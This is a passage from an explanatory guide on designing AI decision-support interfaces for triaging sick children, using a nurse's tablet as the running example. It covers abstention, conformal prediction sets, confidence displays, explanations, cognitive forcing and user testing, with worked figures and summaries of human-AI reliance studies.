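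| The input is unusable | "No oxygen reading. Warm the finger and try again." | Repeat the measurement, and phone the doctor if it keeps failing |

The boy's case is uncertain because his true risk could be on either side of the 10 percent threshold. A child with an estimated risk of 50 percent isn't uncertain in this sense, because the nurse would refer her whether the true figure was 40 or 60. Similarly, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer patients, recommends that when a model can't tell whether a patient will respond to treatment, doctors leave the treatment as it is and monitor the patient more closely or run more tests.

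The software should check for these problems in the reverse order of the table, because a false oxygen reading can produce a score of 1 or 99 percent, which looks certain.

A mother who uses the program at home may take "unable to assess" as good news. Her version of each message should end with something she can do, such as "Take your child to the clinic today."

### Recognising a case outside the tool's scope

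Some limits are easy to enforce because the designers know them in advance. If the model learned only from data on children over two months old, the tablet can ask for the child's age and refuse to score a three-week-old baby.

Unforeseen cases are harder to catch. One common method measures how far a child's readings are from those of the most similar children in the training data. The designers measure this distance for ordinary test cases and set a limit that 99 percent of them fall within. The tablet then refuses to score any child beyond the limit, which includes about 10 of every 1,000 ordinary children. If only 2 in 1,000 children are out of scope and the detector catches both, 10 of its 12 refusals are false alarms. That may be acceptable when a refusal leads only to a phone call. The detector has no information beyond the recorded readings, so it would accept a boy with ordinary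 readings whose sister has meningitis.

An AI system's high confidence can't replace a check of its answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments with questions written to be hard for both people and AI. One AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

### What a refusal achieves

Abstention means designing a system to give no advice on some cases. Suppose another invented model advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 150 of them, or 15 percent. Its designers then make it decline to advise on the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If 86 of the errors are in that group, the other 800 cases contain 64 errors, and the error rate among answered cases falls to 8 percent.

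Refusing 200 cases at random would have removed only about 30 errors and left the error rate at 15 percent. Using the confidence figure to choose which cases to refuse removed 86, which shows how well the figure identifies the model's mistakes.

A developer could truthfully advertise the 8 percent, but someone still has to decide the other 200 cases, and the total number of errors depends on who decides them.

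| Who decides the 200 refused cases | Error rate on them | Errors on them | Errors in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as before | 43% | 86 | 150 |
| A district doctor by phone | 20% | 40 | 104 |
| The nurse alone | 50% | 100 | 164 |

Abstention reduces errors only if the person who takes the refused cases gets fewer than 43 percent of them wrong. The nurse's usual error rate isn't enough to judge this, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that people working without help made more mistakes on examples where the model was more uncertain.

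The designers should also ask whether the doctor has time for 200 calls. If no doctor is available, the tablet needs a default action. Referring all 200 children would avoid missing an infection among them, but it might fill the hospital.

Refusing more cases doesn't always make a system safer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) explains that developers can choose a refusal point that guarantees a given accuracy with high probability, but the accuracy they can guarantee eventually falls as refusals leave fewer answered cases to test it on. For example, if a system makes 64 errors in 800 answered cases, the observed error rate is 8 percent and the true rate could be about 6 to 10 percent. If it answered only 100 cases and made 4 errors, the observed rate would be 4 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent.

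Designers could instead let operators decide when to mute the system. In the trivia tournaments, teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have otherwise. However, 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than the best moment. The players were experienced and found out at once whether an answer was right. The nurse may never learn what happened to a child she sent home, so she would probably take much longer to notice that a tool was failing.

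### Building a prediction set

A system can also give a list of possible answers instead of refusing. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long that list, called a prediction set, needs to be. The designers choose how often the list should contain the right answer, for example 90 percent of the time. The standard version has four steps:

1. Collect 500 calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
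2. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A high score means that the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 451st as the cut-off. The position comes from (500 + 1) × 0.9 = 450.9, rounded up.
4. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and list each answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

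Suppose the 451st score is 0.80. The list then includes every answer with a probability of at least 20 percent. For three invented children with a fever, the method gives these sets:

| Child | Viral infection | Malaria | Pneumonia | Meningitis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 8% | 5% | 2% | Viral infection |
| B | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | Viral infection, malaria |
| C | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% | Viral infection, malaria, pneumonia |

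A longer list means more uncertainty. The 90 percent figure comes from ranking the scores. If the new child comes from the same population as the 500 calibration children, the score for her true illness is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 501st when added to theirs. In 451 of those 501 positions, or just over 90 percent, the score is no higher than the cut-off. This holds for any model, although a poor model needs longer lists.

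A nurse shouldn't use the list to rule out dangerous illnesses. Child C's list, for example, leaves out meningitis, which has a 10 percent probability and could kill her. The method doesn't account for how harmful each illness is, so the designers have to add a rule for any illness that is too dangerous to leave out.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds on average over all cases. At the rural clinic, where 10 percent of children have a severe infection, a tablet that listed only "no severe infection" for every child would reach 90 percent coverage and miss every infected child. Designers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for infected children, but they need enough infected children in the calibration data.

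Average coverage also doesn't apply to the short lists that an operator is most likely to trust. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases get a list with one answer, and 90 of those answers are wrong. The other 400 get longer lists, 10 of which lack the right answer. Overall, 90 percent of the lists contain the right answer, but the single answers are right only 85 percent of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* criticises several publications for treating one-answer lists as a way to select accurate predictions.

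The number of calibration cases matters too. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on too few cases because the guarantee formally holds for any number. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that designers might have collected, but a clinic has only one. A clinic's actual coverage will usually be between 87 and 92 percent with 500 cases, but could be from about 75 to 99 percent with 20.

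A change in the patients can break the guarantee. If the designers collected the 500 cases in the dry season, malaria may be much more common among the children who arrive after the rains, and the new scores would no longer be equally likely to take each position. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, saw this when they added blur, snow or frost to photographs. The median set for hard photographs grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the kind of damage, but coverage in their informal checks was only about 80 percent, against a target of 95. A sudden increase in set size can therefore be a sign that the cases have changed, but the larger sets may still miss the target coverage.

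### What people do with prediction sets

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked 2,751 people to sort images into 16 categories. Some participants had to choose from the prediction set, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate across the whole range of useful set sizes. Without help, people were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the model's first choice was right 84.8 percent of the time.

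This suggests that people who are allowed to choose an answer outside the set often do so even when the set contains the right one. But people who must choose from the set will always be wrong when the right answer is missing. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study people who would have been right on their own but fail because the system restricts them. Their method limits how often this happens but lowers average accuracy somewhat. The nurse should always be able to choose an answer outside the set because, unlike the people sorting images, she can notice evidence the system lacks, such as a stiff neck that the tablet has no field for.

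Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit when a model's list of possible answers varies in length with its uncertainty. In their main trial, 450 people labelled briefly shown objects, emotions in online comments or names in sentences. They had no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set, which varied in length and contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer list.

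Accuracy was higher with conformal sets than with three-answer lists on all three tasks, including 59.1 percent compared with 55.4 percent on the emotion task. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. But conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so it's unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from the information about uncertainty and how much from having fewer wrong answers to read. Conformal sets didn't consistently save time.

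The model's top answer was right for 67.2 percent of the emotions, so people who saw the conformal sets did about 8 points worse than the model alone. A list doesn't show which answer is the model's top one. If people have no useful evidence to add, the top answer may be better advice than a list.

Zhang and colleagues tested harder conditions with 599 people, who chose from 1,000 possible labels for each photograph. On damaged photographs that were easy for the model, accuracy was 89.6 percent with the model's first choice and 79.5 percent with the conformal set, although both always contained the right answer. Conformal sets helped more on damaged photographs that were hard for the model:

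| Hard, damaged photographs | No advice | First choice | Ten most likely labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets, 30 labels on average | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets, 91 labels on average | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the top row, refusing to advise would have helped people who saw only the model's first choice but taken useful clues away from people who saw the set. In the bottom row, people did as well without advice as with the set, and much better than with the ten most likely labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that withholding advice may be best for such cases. A clinic would have to test this on its own cases, because the photographs in each row came from a selection of only 10.

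Prediction sets in medicine can also be longer than they should be. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A nurse who gets such a list has to rule out illnesses that an expert would not have considered.

Prediction sets can also help more with some groups of cases than with others. In one experiment in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues asked 200 people to identify workers' occupations from photographs. With ordinary conformal sets, coverage differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between the age groups in the photographs. Calculating a separate cut-off for each group reduced the difference to 2.6 points.

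The fairer coverage led to less equal decisions. The groups that were hard for the model had much longer lists, and the largest difference between groups in average length grew from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. With ordinary sets, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of younger people were 1.34 times the odds without help, compared with 1.08 times for older people. With separate cut-offs, the figures were 1.37 and 0.91. The result for older people could be due to chance, but the gap between groups also widened in the study's two other tasks, which used biographies and voice recordings.

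The researchers recommend giving each group lists of similar length. In a clinic, this could leave the right illness off the list more often for malnourished children, so adopting the rule without checking missed infections in each group would be dangerous. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) advises against generalizing about the best level of coverage from any single experiment.

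### Showing a percentage

A confidence percentage takes less space than a list, but how much it helps depends on what the operator already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reanalysed 34,783 answers from 1,088 people who stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. Across four tasks, people improved more where the AI's confidence added more information to their own judgment. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that a percentage based mainly on fast breathing will add little for a nurse who has just counted the boy's breaths.

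Another experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found that adding the AI's probability, a heatmap or an explanation to its prediction didn't measurably improve people's accuracy on puzzles from a set called RAVEN. People were right 24.6 percent of the time on their own and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent of the time with AI predictions.

In the trivia tournaments, teams gave their own answer, saw answers and confidence percentages from two AI teammates, and then decided on a final answer. People needed guidance when they and the AI disagreed, but choosing by the AI's confidence in those cases would have been little better than chance. On one question, an AI with 93 percent confidence answered "carbon", while another with 87 percent correctly answered "nitrogen". The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it.

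Agreement between people and an AI could also mislead. When one AI teammate supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct AI answer 64.5 percent of the time. A second opinion on the nurse's tablet could do similar harm by confirming her mistake.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

LLMs can express doubt in words, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) finds that they systematically fail to convey how uncertain their answers are, which leads people to rely on wrong ones. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding doubt would help by asking 404 people medical questions. Some participants could see answers from a fictional LLM-based search engine. When those answers included a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong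 answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If an LLM adds the phrase to a fifth of its answers at random, it carries no information, and people who respond to it will reject good advice. Designers should therefore not leave the wording to the LLM. They can test a confidence measure on cases with known answers and have the software add a fixed phrase when the measure falls below a chosen level.

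### Whether people act on the uncertainty

People's opinions of a display are weak evidence of how well it works. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people reported more trust in prediction sets than in single predictions, but it had only 15 people in each group, too few to detect a difference in accuracy. In their own study, participants said they would pay an average of $1.78 to keep a display of conformal sets, $1.84 for the ten most likely labels and $1.70 for the single most likely label. People valued the conformal sets no more than the other displays, although the sets had the highest overall accuracy by a small margin.

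Behaviour gives better evidence. Participants in the 450-person trial chose an answer from the conformal set 92 to 99 percent of the time, close to the coverage the researchers had told them to expect. This suggests they took the stated coverage seriously, but it doesn't show that they chose answers outside the set when the correct answer wasn't in it.

To learn whether showing uncertainty helps people, researchers have to measure separately how often they agree with correct advice and how often they recover from wrong advice. In the RAVEN experiment, people who saw the AI's probability recovered from 37.5 percent of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2 percent for people who saw an LLM's explanation. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, 75.8 percent compared with 84.2 percent. Both differences could be due to chance.

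If they were real, the better display would depend on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each error does. Suppose the model gives correct advice in 850 of 1,000 cases. People who see the probability would keep 644 correct answers and fix 56 wrong ones, making 700 correct decisions. People who see the explanation would keep 716 and fix only 24, making 740. Those who see the probability would catch more of the model's mistakes but still make 40 more wrong decisions overall. Showing the probability could be better for the nurse only if the mistakes people catch with it are mostly missed infections and the mistakes they add are mostly unnecessary referrals.

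## Explanations, pauses and training against over-reliance

Designers often add explanations to help people notice an AI's mistakes, but in the RAVEN experiment, people who saw an LLM's explanation still failed to correct most of its mistakes. Designers can also ask operators for their own answer first, make them wait, reward accuracy or train them. All of these safeguards require the operator to be able to tell good advice from bad when she looks closely. The nurse can sometimes do this, but the mother usually can't.

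### When checking is worth the effort

An operator who follows wrong advice may simply have decided that checking it would take too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues made this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance a check reveals the error × harm from the error > effort of checking

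Suppose the tablet is wrong about 1 child in 20, a second examination reveals half of its errors, and the nurse would spend 60 minutes to prevent one error. The second examination is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes of her time, so she would do it if it took one minute but not if it took three.

By this argument, an explanation helps when it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where following a suggested route takes less effort than finding one. In five experiments with 731 people, the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment offered all affected how often people accepted a simulated AI's wrong answers.

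An explanation can also do harm. If it makes a wrong answer sound right, it lowers the chance that a check reveals the error.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. For each RAVEN puzzle, 27 students gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each stage. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, while their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little, from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8 percent.

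The same researchers got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them.

| What the students saw | Agreed with correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
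| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students with LLM explanations did better than the AI's 60 percent. The effort of checking may be part of the reason. The evidence in an LSAT question is written in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text, while someone solving a RAVEN puzzle has to turn the explanation's words back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different AI models and explanations, so the type of task may not be the only cause. Even with the best explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

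In experiments with 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer LLM explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes these experiments and also cites research in which explanations helped people judge when to delegate by showing how the model's reasoning differed from their own.

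Novices may be especially vulnerable to a wrong explanation. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). The trial may have missed a small benefit of correct explanations, but it gives designers a reason to test explanations on cases the model gets wrong as well as cases it gets right.

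An explanation may also misdescribe the model. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would be understandable without it. The nurse could therefore read a sensible reason that had little to do with her patient's score.

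Showing what the model really uses can also be confusing. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust* (2024), 47 intensive-care doctors judged three simulated cases with a system that predicted bloodstream infection. One group saw the ten measurements that most influenced the system's predictions, which doctors don't usually use for this purpose. The other saw familiar clinical measurements. The first group reported less trust in the system, but the groups didn't differ in how often they agreed with it. Every prediction was accurate, so the study can't show whether either display would help a doctor reject a wrong one.

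The best explanation for the nurse would point to something she can check in seconds. For example, the message "This score depends mostly on the low oxygen reading. Warm the finger and measure again" would help her discover a slipped sensor. A paragraph about how fever and fast breathing relate to infection would take longer to read and tell her what she already knows.

### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

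Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. It has three common forms.

| Design | What the nurse would do | How it should help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Enter "refer", "wait" or "send home" before the colour appears | She forms a view that the tablet hasn't influenced | An extra entry for every child |
| Forced wait | Wait some seconds before she sees the advice or acts on it | She has time to think about the case | Time, which matters most in an emergency |
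| Advice on request | Press a button to see the colour | She handles on her own the cases she is sure about | She may not ask when she needs to |

Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs than others did.

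A nurse who dislikes a safeguard can get around it, for example by entering "refer" for every child just to make the colour appear. But people don't always dislike the measures that work. The LSAT students rated the LLM explanations clearest and also did best with them.

Later experiments cast doubt on giving AI advice only when people ask for it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and deliberately used an AI model that got almost all of these questions wrong. In one experiment, people who could ask for the AI's answer did so on an average of 5.27 out of six questions. They were right 11 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people without AI, and said "I don't know" to 2 percent of questions, compared with 32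 percent.

In a separate experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. People were right 7 percent of the time and said "I don't know" to 1 percent of questions, so having to press a button to see the answer had given little protection. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do, but not whether AI advice helps on balance.

People who ask for advice can also fail to notice what it leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip. Participants could request a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed a key step. Those who requested it wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of the difference may have come from existing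 differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't prevent over-reliance either. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's. When their trust in the AI was high, they still accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses. A first answer seems to protect people mainly when they feel sure of it. In the 27-student RAVEN experiment, when the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for the most confident. Confident students can be wrong, so answering first may also make some people keep a wrong answer.

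The evidence on waiting is mixed. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second wait after showing the advice reduced over-reliance among people with high trust who were answering school science questions. They also showed people with low trust the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice, hoping they would take it more seriously, but this did little to improve their decisions.

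If the nurse sees 40 children a day, a 30-second wait for each would take 20 minutes. If the tablet made her wait only when her answer differed from its own, which might happen with six children, the waits would take three minutes. But this shorter version would not help a child for whom the nurse and the tablet gave the same wrong answer. Neither version should delay help for a child who is having convulsions.

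Making people think for themselves may also preserve their skills. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students who practised with or without tutoring systems based on GPT-4. A basic version raised its users' performance during practice by 48 percent, but they did 17 percent worse than the control group when they later worked without it. A version designed to protect learning reduced this loss. The nurse might lose skill if she stopped assessing children herself, and she would need that skill whenever the tablet's battery ran out.

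### Rewards, feedback and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments used short problems that have a tempting wrong answer but take only seconds to check. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

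In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, and some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the problems. People with access solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. People with access were also more confident (77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for those without), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

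People may reasonably have expected the chatbot to be right more often than it was, so following it wasn't necessarily foolish. But most people accepted wrong answers even when a quick sum would have exposed them. This shows a limit to the argument about effort, since an operator has to suspect an error before a quick check is any use.

More time did not eliminate over-reliance. In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per problem and others had no time limit. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people with no limit still solved only 20.4 percent of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 12.1 percent for those with 30 seconds.

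The third experiment tested rewards and feedback together on 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
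| Wrong advice rejected, among those who consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People who received rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as the other group. But having a wrong chatbot available reduced their accuracy by 18.7 percentage points relative to working alone, compared with 11.7 points in the other group. They had become better at the problems in general, but wrong advice hurt their accuracy at least as much. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

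In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues gave people no feedback but paid them 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. With these incentives, people asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and the share they got right rose from 11 to 16 percent. People with the same incentives but no AI got 27 percent right.

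The nurse probably doesn't need money as motivation, since she already has a sick child in front of her. Feedback could help her more, but she won't get it unless someone arranges it. The hospital could send her a monthly list of what it found in each child she referred. That list would show her which red screens were false alarms but not which green screens missed an infection, so the clinic would also need to phone a sample of families whose children she sent home.

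### Teaching operators where the system fails

A general warning is the simplest form of training, but it doesn't seem to do much, and it doesn't help people identify which advice to doubt. Colombatto and colleagues warned participants that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested they consider checking important information, but those who took the AI's advice still missed the step the researchers had removed. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could be wrong, and physicians with AI-literacy training still followed erroneous advice.

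More specific training could help the nurse see when a check is worth her time. Suppose she learns that the tablet is wrong about 1 in 5 malnourished children, but only 1 in 20 children overall. If the other figures stay the same, checking a malnourished child is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 60, or six minutes of her time, so a three-minute examination becomes worthwhile. But none of the experiments described here taught people such a pattern, so they can't show whether a nurse would remember it on a busy day.

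Designers who know about a pattern like this should first try to correct it in the software, for example by recalibrating the model for malnourished children. Training is more useful for errors the software can't detect, such as missing a danger sign that the tablet has no field for.

The practice cases need a realistic mix of right and wrong advice. If half of them contain wrong advice but the tablet is wrong about only 1 child in 20, the nurse may learn to reject good advice. She also needs to know how good her judgment is. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. A trainer could have the nurse judge 40 past cases, then show her how her results compare with the tablet's.

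### Interfaces that adapt to the user's trust

Some operators follow too much advice and others reject too much, so a safeguard that helps one group can harm the other. Srinivasan and Thomason had people solve 30 problems each with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after every problem. Doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

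The researchers then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this on laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and both groups made better decisions. They also tested it with a real LLM, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each condition. The figures cover questions on which the person and the LLM initially disagreed.

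| | Same display for everyone | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always get explanations see many misleading ones and stop trusting them.

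This approach would be hard to use in a clinic. The participants learned the right answer after every problem and then reported their trust, but the nurse may never learn what was wrong with a child and has no time to rate trust in the tablet 40 times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from other information, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust, where 1 would be a perfect match, and no method detected very high or very low trust well.

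High trust is reasonable if the system is reliable. A nurse who rates her trust in a very accurate tablet 9 out of 10 may make worse decisions if it keeps giving her reasons to doubt its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare the user's trust with the AI's reliability, and recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust.

### When the operator cannot check the answer

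If the mother uses the program at home, she has almost no chance of spotting a wrong answer, however hard she tries. She can't tell a sound medical explanation from a plausible but wrong one, and a ten-second wait won't give her the knowledge to do so. She already has a very strong reason to get the decision right. Feedback would come too late, because she may use the program only a few times.

The best safeguard for the mother is therefore to have someone else check the advice before she sees it. Afroogh and colleagues argue for a similar shift across AI research, with qualified experts testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards. Their position paper doesn't test the idea on users, but the approach doesn't depend on the mother making a judgment she can't make.

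The program can still ask her about things she can see, so before it calculates a score, it should ask whether the boy is unable to drink, is hard to wake or has had a convulsion. If he has any of these danger signs, the program should say "Take him to hospital now", whatever the model predicts. For other children, it should give advice only if the developers have tested it on similar children whose parents entered the information. Otherwise, it should tell her to call or visit the clinic. These rules will send some healthy children to the clinic, so the designers need to weigh those visits against missed infections, as they did when they set the threshold.

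## Testing the interface with its intended users

The nurse's tablet now has three colours, separate messages for doubtful cases and bad readings, and perhaps a rule that she enters her own view first. The designers know what each part means because they built it, so they have to watch nurses use it to learn whether nurses understand it and make better decisions with it. The test should use past cases with known outcomes. No patient's treatment depends on the answers, so the test can include advice the designers know is wrong.

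### How to run the test

Checking comprehension takes only a few people. A researcher shows a nurse each screen and asks her what it means, what she would do next and what it does not rule out. If she says a green screen means the child is healthy, the designers should change the wording before they measure nurses' decisions.

Good user ratings are weak evidence that a tool improves decisions, as with displays of uncertainty. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that marks signs of autism in a child's medical records and suggests a diagnosis. About 90 percent of the 21 clinicians found it quick to learn, but the clinicians as a group were right in 57 percent of cases with it and 67 percent without it. The difference could be due to chance.

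The main test has six steps:

1. Recruit nurses from clinics like those that will use the tablet, including some who are new to the job. For the home version, recruit parents.
2. Choose past cases in which the child's outcome is known. Include red screens for children who did not need hospital and green screens for children who did.
3. Ask each nurse to decide on every case without the tablet, and record her decision and how sure she is.
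4. Show her the tablet's advice and let her decide again.
5. Wait until the end to tell her which answers were right.
6. Compare the scores of the nurses alone, the tablet alone, and the nurses with the tablet on the same cases.

Researchers often don't recruit the intended users. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In nearly half, the task had little to do with the participants' expertise. Such experiments can reveal general habits but not how an experienced nurse will respond to a red screen.

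Most of the 22 experiments recorded participants' answers both before and after the advice. This shows whether the advice changed the decision, but answering first also guards against over-reliance. So if the finished tablet will show its colour at once, one group in the test should see it at once too. Another group should decide twice without the tablet, because people sometimes change their answers on a second look even without advice.

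### One hundred cases

Suppose a nurse decides whether to refer each of 100 children. She is right on 70 without advice. The tablet's advice is right on 85, and both are right on 59. The table shows what happens after she sees the advice, assuming she keeps her answer whenever the tablet agrees with it.

| Nurse alone | Tablet | Cases | Nurse right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 59 | 59 |
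| Right | Wrong | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 26 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 82 |

The nurse scores 82 with the tablet, compared with 70 for her alone and 85 for the tablet alone. If she had always picked the right side when they disagreed, she would have scored 96: the 59 points that both earn alone, the 11 that only she earns, and the 26 that only the tablet earns.

Two measures describe how well she chose:

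- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switched to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the tablet was right. Here it is 18 of 26, or 69 percent.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the tablet was wrong. Here it is 5 of 11, or 45 percent.

Older measures use larger denominators. Over-reliance is often measured as the share of all wrong advice that a person ends up agreeing with, here 10 of 15, or 67 percent. But in four of those ten cases, the nurse had already made the same mistake without the tablet. Under-reliance, measured as the share of all correct advice that she rejected, is 8 of 85, or 9 percent. That looks small because she already had the right answer in 59 of the 85 cases. Correct advice could have helped her only in the other 26, and she rejected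 it in 8 of them, or 31 percent. Anyone who reports a reliance figure should therefore say which cases it covers.

When the nurse and the tablet disagree in the table, she adopts its correct advice in 18 cases and its wrong advice in 6, so she does better with the tablet than alone. To do better than the tablet alone, she would have to reject wrong advice in more cases than she rejects correct advice, but she rejects wrong advice in 5 cases and correct advice in 8. Because the total of 82 counts every mistake equally, the designers should also report missed infections and unnecessary referrals separately.

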